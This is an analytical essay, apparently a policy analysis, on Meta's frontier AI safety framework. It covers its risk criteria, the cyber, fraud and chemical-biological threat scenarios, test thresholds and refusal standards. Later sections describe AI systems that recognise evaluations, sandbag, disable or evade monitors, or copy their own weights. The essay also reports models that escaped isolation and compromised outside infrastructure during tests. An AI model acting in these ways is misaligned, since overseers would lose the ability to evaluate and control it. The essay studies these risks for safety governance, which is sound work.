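A risk must be either "instantaneous" or "irremediable", but it doesn't have to be both. A nerve agent released in a crowd meets this criterion because it acts at once, even if doctors can save many of the victims. A harm that builds up over ten years meets it if no feasible measure can stop or reverse the harm.

Meta did not explain why it included this criterion. The reason is probably that society can respond to slow, repairable harms after a model's release but has to prevent sudden or permanent ones beforehand. This reasoning is sensible, but it assumes that somebody will notice the slow harms in time and have the power to act.

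In April 2026 Meta added a statement that some catastrophic harms "may unfold gradually or be partially remediable". The framework sets no thresholds for these harms. Meta called them serious and said it addresses them through other safety and integrity processes.

Read literally, the statement allows Meta to leave a harm to other processes just because it is gradual, but under the criterion a gradual harm still belongs in the framework if nobody can remedy it. Meta also did not name those processes or say what results from them would stop a release.

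A commitment in the framework may have a legal force that an unnamed internal process lacks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues point out that it also provides for fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

### Fraud as a test of the criteria

One of the six outcomes Meta included, widespread economic damage from large-scale, long-running scams, fits the criteria poorly. Meta's example is "pig butchering", in which a fraudster befriends a victim online, often over months, and then talks them into a fake investment.

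The causal pathway for fraud is clear enough, since a model would win the victims' trust, keep up the deception across several platforms, evade the platforms' defences and move the money. Simulating this is harder. By April 2026, Meta had a numerical trigger for network attacks. A model with a success rate of at least 75% in any category of simple hacking challenges, given ten attempts at each, had to go on to harder tests. For fraud, Meta planned to have experts study the scam trade, find the bottlenecks, and then write a test and set a threshold for each ability that might remove one. Fourteen months after adding fraud to the framework, Meta had published a way of devising tests for it but no actual test. Meta still left out physical autonomy, even though it had at least sketched a test for that risk.

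Whether the damage would be catastrophic depends on its size. Meta defines a catastrophic outcome as one with a devastating impact "on humanity", and scams can ruin thousands of families without reaching that scale. Defrauding many millions of people might qualify, but Meta gave no figure. The 2026 wording is, if anything, less demanding, because "significant financial loss" to individuals or organisations is enough.

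Scams of this kind already exist, so the outcome can be net new only because of its scale or cost. Meta's 2025 threat scenario requires the model to automate the whole scam for significantly less than criminals charge on the black market. The outcome itself has no cost requirement. It refers to widespread damage from fraud at scale, which scam centres staffed by people already cause. Meta acknowledged these centres in 2026, when it described how AI could free them from "manual bottlenecks".

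Fraud therefore counts as net new only if the outcome is defined to include the cost given in the scenario. That reading is fair, because Meta's criterion explicitly allows for cost, but it is also generous, because almost any existing crime would count as net new if someone described it as cheaper.

Fraud doesn't become instantaneous or irremediable when it gets cheaper or happens on a larger scale. A scam that takes months will take just as long when a model runs a million copies of it. During that time, banks can freeze accounts, platforms can remove fake profiles and the police can warn the public. Afterwards, banks or governments can repay at least some of the money.

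Meta kept fraud in the framework, although it looks like the sort of gradual, partly remediable harm that Meta assigned to its other processes in 2026. Meta's best defense would be that automated laundering makes the money unrecoverable, which may be true for many victims. But a bank can compensate a customer without catching the thief, and people the scammers have not yet reached can still avoid losing money.

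So Meta did not apply its criteria strictly, and it must have relied heavily on expert judgement to choose the risks. It may have had a good reason to be lenient about fraud, since scammers look for victims on its platforms (Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp) and its staff presumably know the problem well, but it did not give this reason. Because Meta included fraud, whose harm is slow and can be partly remedied, it cannot justify leaving out another risk only on the grounds that the harm is slow or can be remedied. A risk that it rejected might have qualified if Meta had applied the criteria as leniently.

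### Grades from outside

Stelling and colleagues scored each of the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published each of the 780 scores with supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement. The criteria for risk identification cover how well a company classifies known risks, searches for unknown ones and models how a risk could turn into harm.

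All the companies, including Meta, scored poorly overall, from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Risk identification had the lowest median of the four areas, at 16%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 47% for risk identification, so better practices already existed, but no company had adopted all of them.

Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. According to Stelling and colleagues, current frameworks tend to focus on predefined categories, such as CBRN weapons and cyberattack, and do not define a process for detecting new threats. Meta's two domains come from those categories.

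Meta's threat modelling workshops are one way to identify risks, but Stelling and colleagues were looking for open-ended red teaming, in which testers probe a model without deciding beforehand which dangers they expect to find. Such testing may reveal dangers that experts in a workshop could not list because nobody had thought of them.

The percentages need some care because SaferAI measured the companies against a standard that its own staff had helped write and that draws on industries with decades of practice. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They graded written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, looks at more than the frameworks. Its AI Safety Index uses 33 indicators, so a company's grade reflects much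 besides its choice of risks.

SaferAI's grades date from December 2025, so they apply to Meta's first framework. The April 2026 edition somewhat improves the search for new risks by committing Meta to draw on published research, user feedback, serious incidents and near misses. But a risk found this way must still meet all four criteria, so if a near miss revealed a danger that nobody knew how to simulate, Meta would not set a threshold for it.

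## The six outcomes in scope: cyberattack, fraud, and chemical and biological weapons

Meta listed six catastrophic outcomes in 2025, three in cybersecurity and three in chemical and biological weapons, and wrote eight threat scenarios for them. The table uses Meta's labels, in which "CB" stands for chemical and biological. Cyber 2 concerns zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws attackers can exploit before the software's maker has had a chance to fix them.

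| Outcome, 2025 | Attacker | Threat scenario | Cost or time condition | Examples of enabling capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber 1: automated compromise of a well-defended corporate network | No particular attacker | The model runs the whole attack, for ransom or to steal a company's critical intellectual property | Much cheaper than black-market services, or quick, or both | Solving complex hacking challenges as well as a professional |
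| Cyber 2: automated discovery and exploitation of critical zero-day vulnerabilities before defenders can fix them | No particular attacker | The model finds and exploits flaws in popular, well-protected software that would take expert teams a month or more on average to find | Same as Cyber 1 | Reliably finding and exploiting flaws in complex, real programs |
| Cyber 3: widespread economic damage from large-scale, long-running fraud | No particular attacker | The model runs whole scams, from winning a victim's trust to moving the money | Much cheaper than black-market services | Carrying out long online tasks that require planning and the use of websites and tools |
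| CB 1: spread of known medium-impact biological and chemical weapons | Small cells with low or moderate skill | The cell becomes able to succeed at complex chemical and biological work, or to carry out complex laboratory protocols consistently | None | Graduate-level and specialist knowledge, clear explanations for non-experts, reproducing protocols, interpreting data |
| CB 2: spread of high-impact biological weapons equivalent to known ones | Well-resourced, highly skilled groups | The group obtains a high-impact agent and scales up production, or improves a medium-impact agent to match one | None | PhD-level proficiency in the relevant specialty, use of biological design tools |
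| CB 3: development of high-impact biological weapons with novel capabilities | Highly skilled groups with extensive resources | The group develops a novel agent meaningfully faster | None, apart from the faster development itself | Same as CB 2 |

### Price in the cyber outcomes, skill in the weapons outcomes

The cyber scenarios set a price or time condition for any attacker, while the weapons scenarios specify the attacker and set no price. Meta did not explain the difference, but its "net new" criterion partly explains it. Criminals already run large scams, and several states have made chemical and biological weapons, so often the only thing new is a lower price or a less skilled attacker.

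This explains CB 2 less well, because the well-resourced, highly skilled groups it describes closely resemble the state programmes that built such weapons in the twentieth century. Meta presumably meant groups outside government, or states without a programme, but it said only that it had considered both state and non-state actors.

Price matters so much in cybercrime because criminals can hire hackers. Suppose that hiring someone to attack a mid-sized company costs $10,000, and that one attack in twenty brings in a ransom of $100,000. The average return is $5,000, less than the attack costs, so few criminals will bother. If an AI system cuts the cost to $500, an attack no more sophisticated than before becomes worth trying against every company of that size.

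A group seeking a biological weapon would find it much harder to hire the expertise, so the skill of its own members matters more. Far more people have a little scientific training than have a doctorate in the relevant specialty, so a model that helps novices adds many potential attackers, while one that helps experts mainly increases the harm a few can do. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum found full agreement only that it is important to measure help to low-skilled people. Several developers, including Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, also had thresholds for skilled groups.

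Meta paired less skilled attackers with medium-impact weapons and highly skilled attackers with high-impact ones. No outcome covers a novice with a high-impact weapon, but the gap is probably harmless, because a model that could help a novice develop one would very likely also meet the CB 1 scenarios. A more practical problem is that Meta did not define its levels of skill or impact. Anthropic's threshold, as quoted by the Frontier Model Forum, applied to attackers with a basic scientific education, funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. Researchers need that kind of detail to recruit volunteers for an uplift study.

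Other developers ranked the same dangers by severity. OpenAI rated a model "high" risk if it gave a novice meaningful help making a known weapon, and "critical" if it enabled an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel one. Microsoft also had separate levels for different combinations of skill and weapon. Meta's levels depended only on how much a model would help with a scenario. A model that uniquely enabled CB 1 would have had the same rating as one that uniquely enabled CB 3, although the novel biological weapon in CB 3 could be far more destructive.

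The Forum warned that information alone may not be enough to make a biological weapon, because the attacker still needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. It therefore recommended using the threshold for novices mainly to decide when to investigate further or add safeguards. Meta likewise let its evaluators consider an attacker's access to laboratories and restricted materials. These barriers are less reassuring in CB 2 and CB 3, where Meta's scenarios give the attackers ample resources.

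### Why the full scenarios are secret

Meta gave nearly the same reason in both editions for withholding the detailed steps of each scenario: it was still working out how to balance transparency and security.

The secrecy about weapons is easy to defend. A full list of the steps and the skills each requires would help testers, but it would also show an attacker where to concentrate. Governments hold some of the relevant knowledge, and Meta noted in 2026 that threat modelling for certain catastrophic risks has to involve government officials.

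The case is weaker for the network attack, because Meta's summary names the main stages. Meta may have come to a similar view. The April 2026 edition of its framework describes sample tests for Cyber 1 and Cyber 2 in some detail, but still gives no score at which a model's biological or chemical knowledge becomes dangerous.

Meta's secrecy makes the weapons scenarios hard for outsiders to check. Most of the published enabling capabilities are kinds of knowledge, such as PhD-level proficiency in a specialty. Readers cannot tell which specialties Meta tests, how well a model has to perform, or whether the unpublished capabilities address obstacles that knowledge alone would not remove.

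### How the outcomes changed in April 2026

In the April 2026 edition, all three cyber outcomes include large-scale casualties or "significant financial loss." In the 2025 versions, Cyber 1 and Cyber 2 described technical feats, and only Cyber 3 mentioned damage.

Suppose, for example, a model helps criminals shut down a hospital that runs outdated software, and patients die. In 2025 this attack would not have fitted Cyber 1, because the hospital was not well defended. It fits the 2026 scenario if the hospital's security is typical of hospitals. But a sophisticated break-in that does little harm no longer counts.

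Meta didn't say how large a "significant" loss must be. The attacker's possible goals still include holding one company to ransom or stealing all its critical intellectual property, so the loss of a single company may be enough. "Large-scale casualties" is a much higher threshold. Leaving "significant" undefined probably makes the cyber list more inclusive, but it also lets Meta decide that a particular loss is too small.

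In Cyber 2, Meta removed the condition that attackers exploit the flaw before defenders can find and fix it. This is an improvement, because a fix protects only those who install it, and some organisations take months to do so. Meta also dropped the condition that the software have the best available protections against exploitation. The scenario still covers only flaws that would take human experts at least a month to find, so it leaves out easily found flaws in neglected software.

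Cyber 3 changed most. In 2025 the model had to automate a scam from beginning to end. The 2026 scenario lists the parts of a scam joined by "and/or", including choosing victims, writing messages, inventing personalities and moving funds. Automating only some of them can be enough if it makes scams significantly larger and much cheaper or faster. Meta also added extortion to the outcome, and phishing and impersonation to the scenario.

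Meta's examples of enabling capabilities for fraud also became much more useful. The 2025 example was the ability to carry out tasks that involve planning, operating a user interface and using tools. Any good AI agent can do this. Help Net Security, for instance, described Meta's own Muse Wonder models as built for agents that prepare insurance claims, review leases and develop software. Testing for such general competence would flag most commercial agents and reveal little about fraud. In 2026, Meta gave two narrower examples: moving and laundering money at scale while adapting to the controls against it, and running tens of thousands of realistic accounts that get past verification.

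Meta extended CB 2 to chemical weapons. The 2025 list included only medium-impact chemical weapons, so a skilled group that used a model to produce a high-impact one would have matched none of the six outcomes. CB 3 still covers only biological weapons, so novel chemical weapons have no outcome of their own. Meta also widened the scenario about improving an existing agent, which now starts from any "lower-impact" agent instead of the medium-impact one specified in 2025.

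Meta also dropped the scenario in which a small cell of novices consistently carries out complex laboratory protocols. In the scenario that replaced it, a cell learns to make an otherwise low-impact attack more harmful. The remaining CB 1 scenario previously required the cell to gain "scientific and operational capabilities" and now requires only scientific ones.

The laboratory scenario had been one of the framework's strengths. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum singled out Amazon's and Meta's thresholds because they required reliable or consistent results, which connects what a person knows to what that person can do. Without this scenario, a model that supplies knowledge but little practical help can more easily qualify as dangerous, which is cautious. However, the text now gives evaluators less direct guidance to study people at a laboratory bench. They could still do so, because the remaining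 scenario refers to people who "succeed" at complex work.

Meta's change log also omits all of these revisions to the cyber and weapons outcomes. The omission matters most for the laboratory scenario, because readers cannot tell whether Meta considered that scenario redundant, too expensive to test, or no longer a useful sign of danger.

### What a 75% score on the cyber test means

For Cyber 1 and Cyber 2, Meta first tests the model on simple "capture the flag" challenges, which have a single target and minimal defences and take a few steps to solve. The model might have to get into one vulnerable machine or solve a puzzle from a past competition. If it scores 75% in any one category of challenge, Meta gives it harder tests. Otherwise, Meta rates it moderate or lower.

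The score is a measure called pass@10, the probability that the model succeeds at least once in ten independent attempts. This makes the bar much lower than it sounds. Let *p* be the probability that the model solves a challenge in one attempt. It fails all ten attempts with probability (1 − *p*)^10, so a score of 75% requires:

1 − (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.75

(1 − *p*)^10 = 0.25

*p* = 1 − 0.25^(1/10) ≈ 0.129

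A model that succeeds in about 13% of its attempts therefore reaches the trigger. A success rate of 5% would give a score of about 40%, and a rate of 20% would give about 89%.

This calculation assumes that all the challenges in a category are equally hard for the model. If the model instead always solved three-quarters of them and never solved the rest, its pass@10 score would still be 75%, but its success rate per attempt would also be 75%. Any other mixture falls between these two cases, so 13% is the lowest average success rate per attempt that can produce the score.

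A low bar makes sense for a first test because criminals can easily have a model try again, and they need to succeed only once. If Meta flags a harmless model, it loses some time on further tests, whereas missing a dangerous one could be much worse. Allowing ten attempts without penalty does favour the model, since an early failure on a real network might alert the defenders, but overestimating the danger is the more cautious error.

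The word "simple" is somewhat misleading because Meta's suggested sources of simple challenges include Cybench, which describes its 40 tasks as professional-level. A model can therefore be capable at hacking by ordinary standards and still stay below the trigger.

Meta's summary of the procedure also contains what must be a drafting error. According to one sentence, models take the harder tests if they score *below* the threshold, which would exempt the most capable models. The rule is correct in the surrounding sentences.

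The harder tests are closer to the scenarios. For Cyber 1, the model faces a network of several machines with standard defences and must get in, gain wider access, move between machines and reach its goal. For Cyber 2, it must find and exploit a serious flaw in a real program of realistic size. Meta bases a "high" rating on "reliable and consistent success", but its example for Cyber 1 requires the model to complete only one network challenge, again with ten attempts. One success in ten is hardly reliable, but the example is the more cautious standard, and Meta would do better to adopt it explicitly.

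Meta's sample test for Cyber 1 is less cautious in one respect, because it requires a successful attack to trigger no alerts, a condition the scenario itself doesn't include. At a small hospital where nobody monitors alerts at night, an attack that triggered them could do as much damage as one that didn't. A model whose attacks always triggered alerts could therefore fail the test and still cause the catastrophe the test is supposed to represent.

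Even a perfect result on a mock network would leave much of Cyber 1 unmeasured. An attack on a test network causes no ransom payments or deaths, so Meta has to judge separately whether a real attack would cause large losses. It also has to estimate what human attackers would charge and how long they would take without frontier AI, to judge whether using it would make the attack much cheaper or faster.

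### What the refusal figures mean

The chemical and biological section of the April 2026 framework sets a numerical standard for safeguards on models that are above the moderate level before mitigation and that Meta wants to deploy outside the company. Meta's example is BioTIER, a refusal test that the biosecurity organisation SecureBio hosts. It covers information that could support the development of biological weapons. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time. When testers use typical adversarial attacks, or jailbreaks, to trick the model into answering, the minimum is 40%.

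A model could therefore pass while giving unsafe answers to one request in five, or to three in five under attack. These are minimum standards, and a released model may do much better. Meta calls the figures illustrative and may set stricter ones for more capable models or riskier kinds of release.

The cyber test gives a model ten attempts to succeed, and giving an attacker ten attempts to get an unsafe answer is also useful. If each attempt independently had a 20% chance of working, the attacker would have about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8^10). At the 60% failure rate allowed under attack, three attempts would give the attacker about a 94% chance.

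Real refusals are not independent in this way. A model might answer the same fifth of the questions every time and refuse the rest, so repeating a refused request would not help. The risk depends on which requests the model answers and how useful the answers are, and an overall refusal rate measures neither. A model that refuses 80% of requests and answers only those about textbook material could be safer than one that refuses 95% but answers requests on the most dangerous topics. Meta partly allows for this by prioritizing the topics it considers most likely to lead to real harm.

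Meta's requirement of 40% safe responses "against all adversarial attacks" in a typical collection is also ambiguous. It could mean that the model must reach 40% against each technique separately, or that 40% of the requests must withstand every technique in turn. The second standard is much stricter, since an attacker who fails with one technique will normally try another.

The figures are more useful as a minimum standard than as proof of safety. A model that falls below them clearly lacks adequate safeguards, and testers can use the percentages to compare versions of a model. But meeting them isn't enough to satisfy Meta's stronger requirement, in the same section, of "defensible evidence demonstrating reliable refusal". For that, Meta would need evidence about persistent attackers, the value of the answers they obtain, and whether its filters and monitoring catch what the model fails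 to refuse. The cyber section has no comparable refusal figure.

### Recent evidence on the scenarios

Attacks on real systems can show things that tests on a mock network cannot. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the company's models, running with reduced safeguards during internal cybersecurity tests, escaped their isolation. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and, without being told to attack it, parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

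The incident makes the technical part of Cyber 1 much harder to dismiss as theoretical, because at least some of the systems belonged to an outside company and were in real use. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the scenario, an attack that causes mass casualties or significant financial loss at an unusually low cost, because a break-in alone establishes neither the harm nor the low cost. No criminal chose the target or collected a ransom, so the incident also does not show how much the same models would help a criminal.

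For Cyber 2, *AI #190*, an issue of thezvi's weekly newsletter, reports that a group used ChatGPT to create a "full-chain" exploit of Chrome, one of the world's most popular programs, in six days and claimed a $250,000 bounty. A full-chain exploit links several flaws to get past a program's successive layers of defence. The large bounty suggests that such exploits are difficult to produce.

The six days can't be compared directly with the month in Meta's scenario, which is the average time that human experts would need without the model. The brief report gives no such estimate for these flaws. It also leaves unclear how much of the work the group did itself. If its members chose where to look and combined the pieces by hand, the discovery was not automated in the 2025 sense. The discovery could still come close to the 2026 scenario, because the model may well have been a material factor.

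This group claimed a reward instead of attacking anyone, which illustrates that Meta has reason not to treat the capability as purely harmful. For a model that reaches its cyber threshold, Meta has committed to studying whether attackers or defenders would gain more. It has also committed to considering special access for defenders, such as major software providers and open-source projects, though this works only while the developer can control who uses the model.

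The evidence on novices attempting biological tasks is more reassuring, though limited. In a randomized trial published in 2026, researchers had 153 novices work in a wet laboratory, where people handle real biological materials. Of those who could use AI models from mid-2025, 5.2% completed the full set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the control group.

The two groups were nearly equal in size, and these percentages correspond to four people in one and five in the other. The trial therefore found no evidence that the models helped novices finish the work, but it can't rule out a sizeable benefit. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from nine percentage points in favour of the control group to six in favour of the group with AI. A six-point benefit would mean that AI roughly doubled the novices' chance of success.

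The trial is closer to the 2025 laboratory scenario than to any of the scenarios that replaced it. A success rate of about one in twenty falls far short of carrying out complex protocols "consistently", so the result is fair evidence that mid-2025 models did not bring ordinary novices to that level. But CB 1 also includes moderately skilled people, who may make better use of a model's advice, and it concerns small cells whose members can share the work. The trial did not address the 2026 scenario about making low-impact attacks more harmful, and newer models may help more than the ones tested.

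A trial of novices also can't test CB 2 or CB 3, which concern whether a model helps attackers who are already experts produce, improve or invent an agent. The Frontier Model Forum recommends using several kinds of evidence for biological thresholds, because a single evaluation is unlikely to be conclusive. It suggests uplift studies to test whether a model helps non-experts solve practical problems, and red teaming by biosafety experts to test whether the model can produce or assess ideas for a biological threat. Benchmarks and representative laboratory tasks can measure how much biological research a model can do by itself. For CB 3, evaluators would also have to estimate how much faster a skilled group could work with the model, which they can't safely measure by having a group build the weapon.

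## Why loss of control and automated AI research were left out in 2025 and added in 2026

In its 2025 framework, Meta gave no separate reason for leaving out loss of control or automated AI research. The closest it came was to mention unnamed "theoretical risks" that might not come from "the technology we are actually building". This could refer to AI systems that escape human control, as many readers would assume, or equally to persuasion.

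Meta's definitions explain more than the remark does. It defined threat modelling as working out how "different threat actors could leverage frontier AI" to produce a catastrophe, and a threat scenario as a description of how such actors might succeed. Suppose that an AI system nobody has misused copies itself to outside computers and resists its developer's attempts to shut it down. This case has no threat actor, because Meta used the term for people and states that use a model. A workshop that followed the definitions could not have counted it as a threat scenario, however likely the experts thought it.

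The 2025 risk levels also suited loss of control poorly. Meta separated moderate from high risk by uplift, which is how much a model helps someone carry out a threat. A model acting on its own isn't helping anyone, so researchers could not form a control group to measure uplift. The critical level fits better, because a model's escape clearly "would not occur without this particular model". But a model could reach that level only through a scenario on Meta's list, which did not include loss of control.

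Meta's statement of scope was broader than its definitions. Meta said the framework covered catastrophic outcomes that could result directly from "the development or release" of a model, and a system that escaped human control during development would fit that description. The text doesn't show whether Meta excluded loss of control on purpose or wrote its definitions with misuse in mind and didn't notice what they ruled out.

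### Autonomy, deception and AI research in the 2025 text

Loss of control and automated AI research do appear in the 2025 framework, but not as risks in their own right. When preparing a model for testing, Meta planned to take into account that automated AI research might make the model easier to improve further. The reason is presumably that a model that can do AI research could help someone strengthen it after the tests. If it could write better hacking tools for itself, for example, its first score on the hacking challenges would understate the danger.

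Meta also said that deception might make test results unreliable. If a model recognised a test about biological weapons and deliberately answered poorly, it would seem to lack the enabling capabilities, and Meta would keep training it. Meta said it would account for this possibility but did not explain how.

Autonomy played the largest part. Meta gave "autonomous cyber operations" as its example of an enabling capability for Cyber 1, the attack on a company network. The fraud scenario required the model to complete long tasks by itself.

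In all these places, these abilities mattered only because of their effect on other risks. A model would not have crossed a threshold just by being able to do the work of Meta's own researchers or by deceiving its testers. Evaluators would have considered these abilities when they rated the model for cyberattack and weapons, and if those ratings were moderate, Meta could have released the model. Still, Meta planned to adjust its tests for both abilities, so it can hardly have thought them purely theoretical.

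### Loss of control and automated research under the four criteria

Meta has not published an assessment of either subject against its four criteria. The judgments below are based on the wording of the criteria and on Meta's later definition of loss of control.

| Criterion | Loss of control | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Experts can describe pathways but disagree about them. Testers can simulate parts, such as whether a model interferes with a monitor | Testers can give a model real research tasks. The path from faster research to catastrophe is much harder to simulate |
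| Catastrophic | Yes, if the system has the means to do great damage | Not by itself, since faster research could also produce better safeguards |
| Net new | Yes, because without advanced AI there is no such system to lose control of | Yes, if AI systems do the research without people |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes, almost by definition, because people cannot feasibly regain control | Unclear, because a company could slow its research down again |

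Loss of control does well on three of Meta's four criteria. If Meta applied the criteria to it at all, the most likely obstacle was plausibility, by which Meta means that testers must be able to simulate the scenario. In April 2026, Meta still described threat modelling for loss of control as "nascent", and it was presumably less mature fourteen months earlier.

Meta did not need to simulate an entire disaster. Its test for Cyber 1 covers a break-in but omits the ransom, the laundering and the damage to the victim. The criterion would probably have allowed a similarly partial test for loss of control, in which a model has the chance to tamper with a monitor in a closed environment.

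Automated research poses a different problem because it is a capability rather than a catastrophe. It could lead to a disaster, a cure for a disease, or both. A company that uses capability thresholds can set one for automated research without specifying what harm would follow. Meta's approach requires naming the disaster first, which made the company more likely to leave automated research out, whatever its experts thought of the risk.

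### Failed controls as outcomes

Meta removed the obstacle in April 2026 by revising its definitions. Threat modelling now identifies how frontier AI "could contribute" to a catastrophe, and a threat scenario includes threat actors only "as relevant". An AI system acting without a human misuser fits both. The definition of a catastrophic outcome still reflects the old view, because the outcome must result from "access to" frontier AI. A system could go out of control inside Meta and harm people without the victims or any criminal ever having had access to it.

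Meta also changed what could count as an outcome. In the other two domains, it lists harms or the spread of weapons. For loss of control, it lists failures of control mechanisms, meaning the technical and organisational measures that let people direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system. The two mechanisms it chose are the ability to evaluate a system before deployment and to monitor it in operation.

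| Outcome | Threat scenario | What the model would have to be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of Control 1: people can no longer evaluate an AI system's safety before deployment | New capabilities and behaviours emerge faster than the organisation can evaluate them | Complete an AI researcher's work consistently and without help |
| Loss of Control 1 | Behaviour in tests consistently fails to predict behaviour in use | Recognise an evaluation and adapt its behaviour to it |
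| Loss of Control 2: people can no longer monitor what an AI system does in operation | The system disables or corrupts its monitors | Recognise monitoring and interfere with it |
| Loss of Control 2 | The system evades its monitors by changing its behaviour | Recognise monitoring and appear to comply |

Automated research entered the framework through the first scenario. If a laboratory needs three weeks to evaluate a model properly, and the AI systems doing its research produce a significantly better model every week, the laboratory will have replaced each model three times by the time its staff finish testing it. This can happen even if no model deceives anyone or has aims of its own.

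Meta treated sabotage and evasion separately because they call for different defences. A company can guard against sabotage by separating the monitoring software from the system it monitors. That does little against evasion, where the system doesn't tamper with the software but behaves in ways the software won't flag.

Meta started from control mechanisms because it reasoned that many routes to loss of control involve the failure of the same few safeguards, while the resulting harm may be impossible to foresee. This is sensible, just as it is sensible for an airline to ground a plane with a broken altimeter without predicting how it would crash.

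Meta links the failed control to a catastrophe by assuming, in a footnote, that catastrophic harm "would eventually materialize" once an AI system stopped performing as intended. It does not think it realistic that such a system would always perform as intended.

The second claim is easy to accept, but the first needs more support. Most software malfunctions do little damage. A malfunction becomes a catastrophe only if the system can cause great harm and people fail to stop it by other means. Meta's general definition of loss of control partly covers these conditions, because it concerns systems with "potential for significant real-world impact" over which people cannot feasibly regain control. The two listed outcomes require much less. A company that has lost its monitoring might notice the loss and switch the system off, and a company that can no longer evaluate its models can decline to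 deploy them.

The new outcomes only partly meet Meta's own criteria. They are plausible in Meta's sense, since each has scenarios that testers can partly simulate. They are net new almost by definition, because nobody could lose the ability to evaluate general-purpose AI if it did not exist. They are catastrophic only if the assumption holds, and irremediable only if nobody can restore the failed control. They are not instantaneous, since Meta expects the harm to come "eventually". Meta called this a "relatively distinct approach" but did not acknowledge any tension with its criteria.

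Meta was probably right to assume that harm would follow from a loss of control. The assumption is cautious, and if Meta had insisted on tracing each failure to a particular disaster, it might have had no threshold for loss of control. But the assumption also brought Meta close to the method it had rejected in 2025. The tests measure what a model can do, and Meta treats enough of certain abilities as dangerous without showing how they would harm anyone.

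The change also matters for models that Meta never releases. Meta considers cyberattack and weapons outcomes more likely to result from hostile use of deployed models, while loss of control may be about as likely under any type of deployment, including internal use. Keeping a model in-house stops most criminals from using it but protects much less against loss of control, especially if Meta's staff rely on the model for research. Meta therefore promised to assess the catastrophic risks of internal use regularly and, where appropriate, to send summaries to the authorities.

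Meta claimed only that "many" pathways run through its control mechanisms, and two further failures have no thresholds yet. In the first, people depend on AI systems so heavily that they lose the ability to oversee them. Staff who leave all checking to an AI system may forget how to do it themselves, and this may go unnoticed until the system malfunctions. In the second, loss of containment, a system gets past the boundaries its developer has set, for instance by copying its own weights elsewhere or acquiring money and computing power. Meta placed both among its emerging risks because the threat models needed more research. It is strange that loss of containment has no threshold, since Meta wrote that it "fundamentally undermines" people's ability to maintain oversight.

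### Checkpoints and harder tests

Meta assesses loss of control in two stages. In the first, evaluators use fairly simple tasks to check whether a model has the minimum abilities that a scenario requires. If the model reaches none of these "capability checkpoints", Meta rates it moderate or lower and requires no specific mitigations. If it reaches at least one, it goes on to harder and more realistic tests.

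Meta gives three examples of checkpoints. In the first, the model must autonomously and consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional familiar with such work at least two hours. In the second, evaluators try to get the model to perform selectively and check whether its results on the chosen tests differ substantially from its results on control tests. In the third, the model gets a main task and a side task with conflicting objectives, and it must do well on the main task alone and nearly as well when it attempts both.

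The two-hour checkpoint resembles METR's "time horizons", which relate a model's success rate to how long tasks take skilled people. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Meta did not specify a success rate. The checkpoint requires the model to succeed "consistently", which is closer to the 80% measure. A later passage, on when Meta's limits for misbehaviour apply, refers to success "in most cases", which could mean anything over half.

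The difference is large. METR fits a curve in which the log-odds of success fall by a constant amount, *b*, each time the task length doubles. For a model with a 50% horizon of *H*₅₀ and an 80% horizon of *H*₈₀:

ln(0.8 / 0.2) = *b* × log₂(*H*₅₀ / *H*₈₀)

If *b* is 0.6, a value chosen only for illustration, the 50% horizon is about five times the 80% horizon. A model with an 80% horizon of two hours would then have a 50% horizon of about ten hours, while a model with a 50% horizon of two hours would have an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes. Two evaluators who read Meta's wording differently could therefore disagree about a model even if they agreed on all its results.

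METR's 80% horizon is the better guide to whether a model reaches the checkpoint, but it isn't conclusive. Meta's phrase "two or more hours" sets no upper limit on task length, and a set of two- to three-hour tasks would be much easier than one that included week-long projects. METR and Meta may also choose different kinds of software task.

A low bar makes sense at this stage, as it does in the cyber tests. The main worry is that a model will pass when it shouldn't. In the two checkpoints on selective performance and side tasks, evaluators try to bring out the behaviour, so they learn what the model can do when it cooperates. A model that could conceal its abilities might also do so in these tests.

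Meta guards against this in the second stage. If evaluators cannot rule out with reasonable confidence that a model can evade detection, that counts against the model. Meta published no such rule for the first stage, which determines whether the second happens. The software checkpoint gives some protection, because a model skilled enough to deceive its evaluators would probably also be a good programmer and would have to hide its programming skill too.

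The harder tests require that the model can complete research tasks typical of a senior research engineer who improves AI capabilities at Meta, that AI progress has accelerated substantially, or both. For the scenarios about deception and monitoring, the model must recognise the evaluation or the monitor, get round it and avoid detection, with high consistency. Two hours of software work is far less demanding than a senior engineer's research, so a model could face the harder tests without reaching the high level.

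Meta also measures a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, as well as its capabilities. Its illustrative limits are a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, and at most 50% on Agent Misalignment, a test for harmful behaviour by a model acting as an agent. These limits apply once a model reaches certain checkpoints.

This is a useful addition, because a model that could disable a monitor but almost never tries is less dangerous than one that often tries. But the limits are lax. If 50% is read as a rate of misbehaviour, a model could act harmfully in half the test situations and still pass. That is a high rate for the models the limits apply to, which have already shown they can do long tasks alone or pursue a hidden task, even though evaluators design the situations to provoke misbehaviour and the rate in ordinary use should be much lower. Meta says that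 it may revise the figures and that they are one part of a wider judgement.

If the harder tests indicate that a model would contribute substantially to a scenario, Meta does more threat modelling and prepares safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It then decides between the high and critical levels, but it published no score that separates them.

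### Testing whether AI progress is accelerating

One of the harder tests concerns the pace of the whole field, and Meta proposed a way to measure it using benchmarks. A model saturates a benchmark when its scores are so high that the benchmark can no longer show improvement. Meta would consider progress to be substantially faster than in the past if, across several domains such as mathematics, science, multimodal reasoning and agentic tasks, two conditions held:

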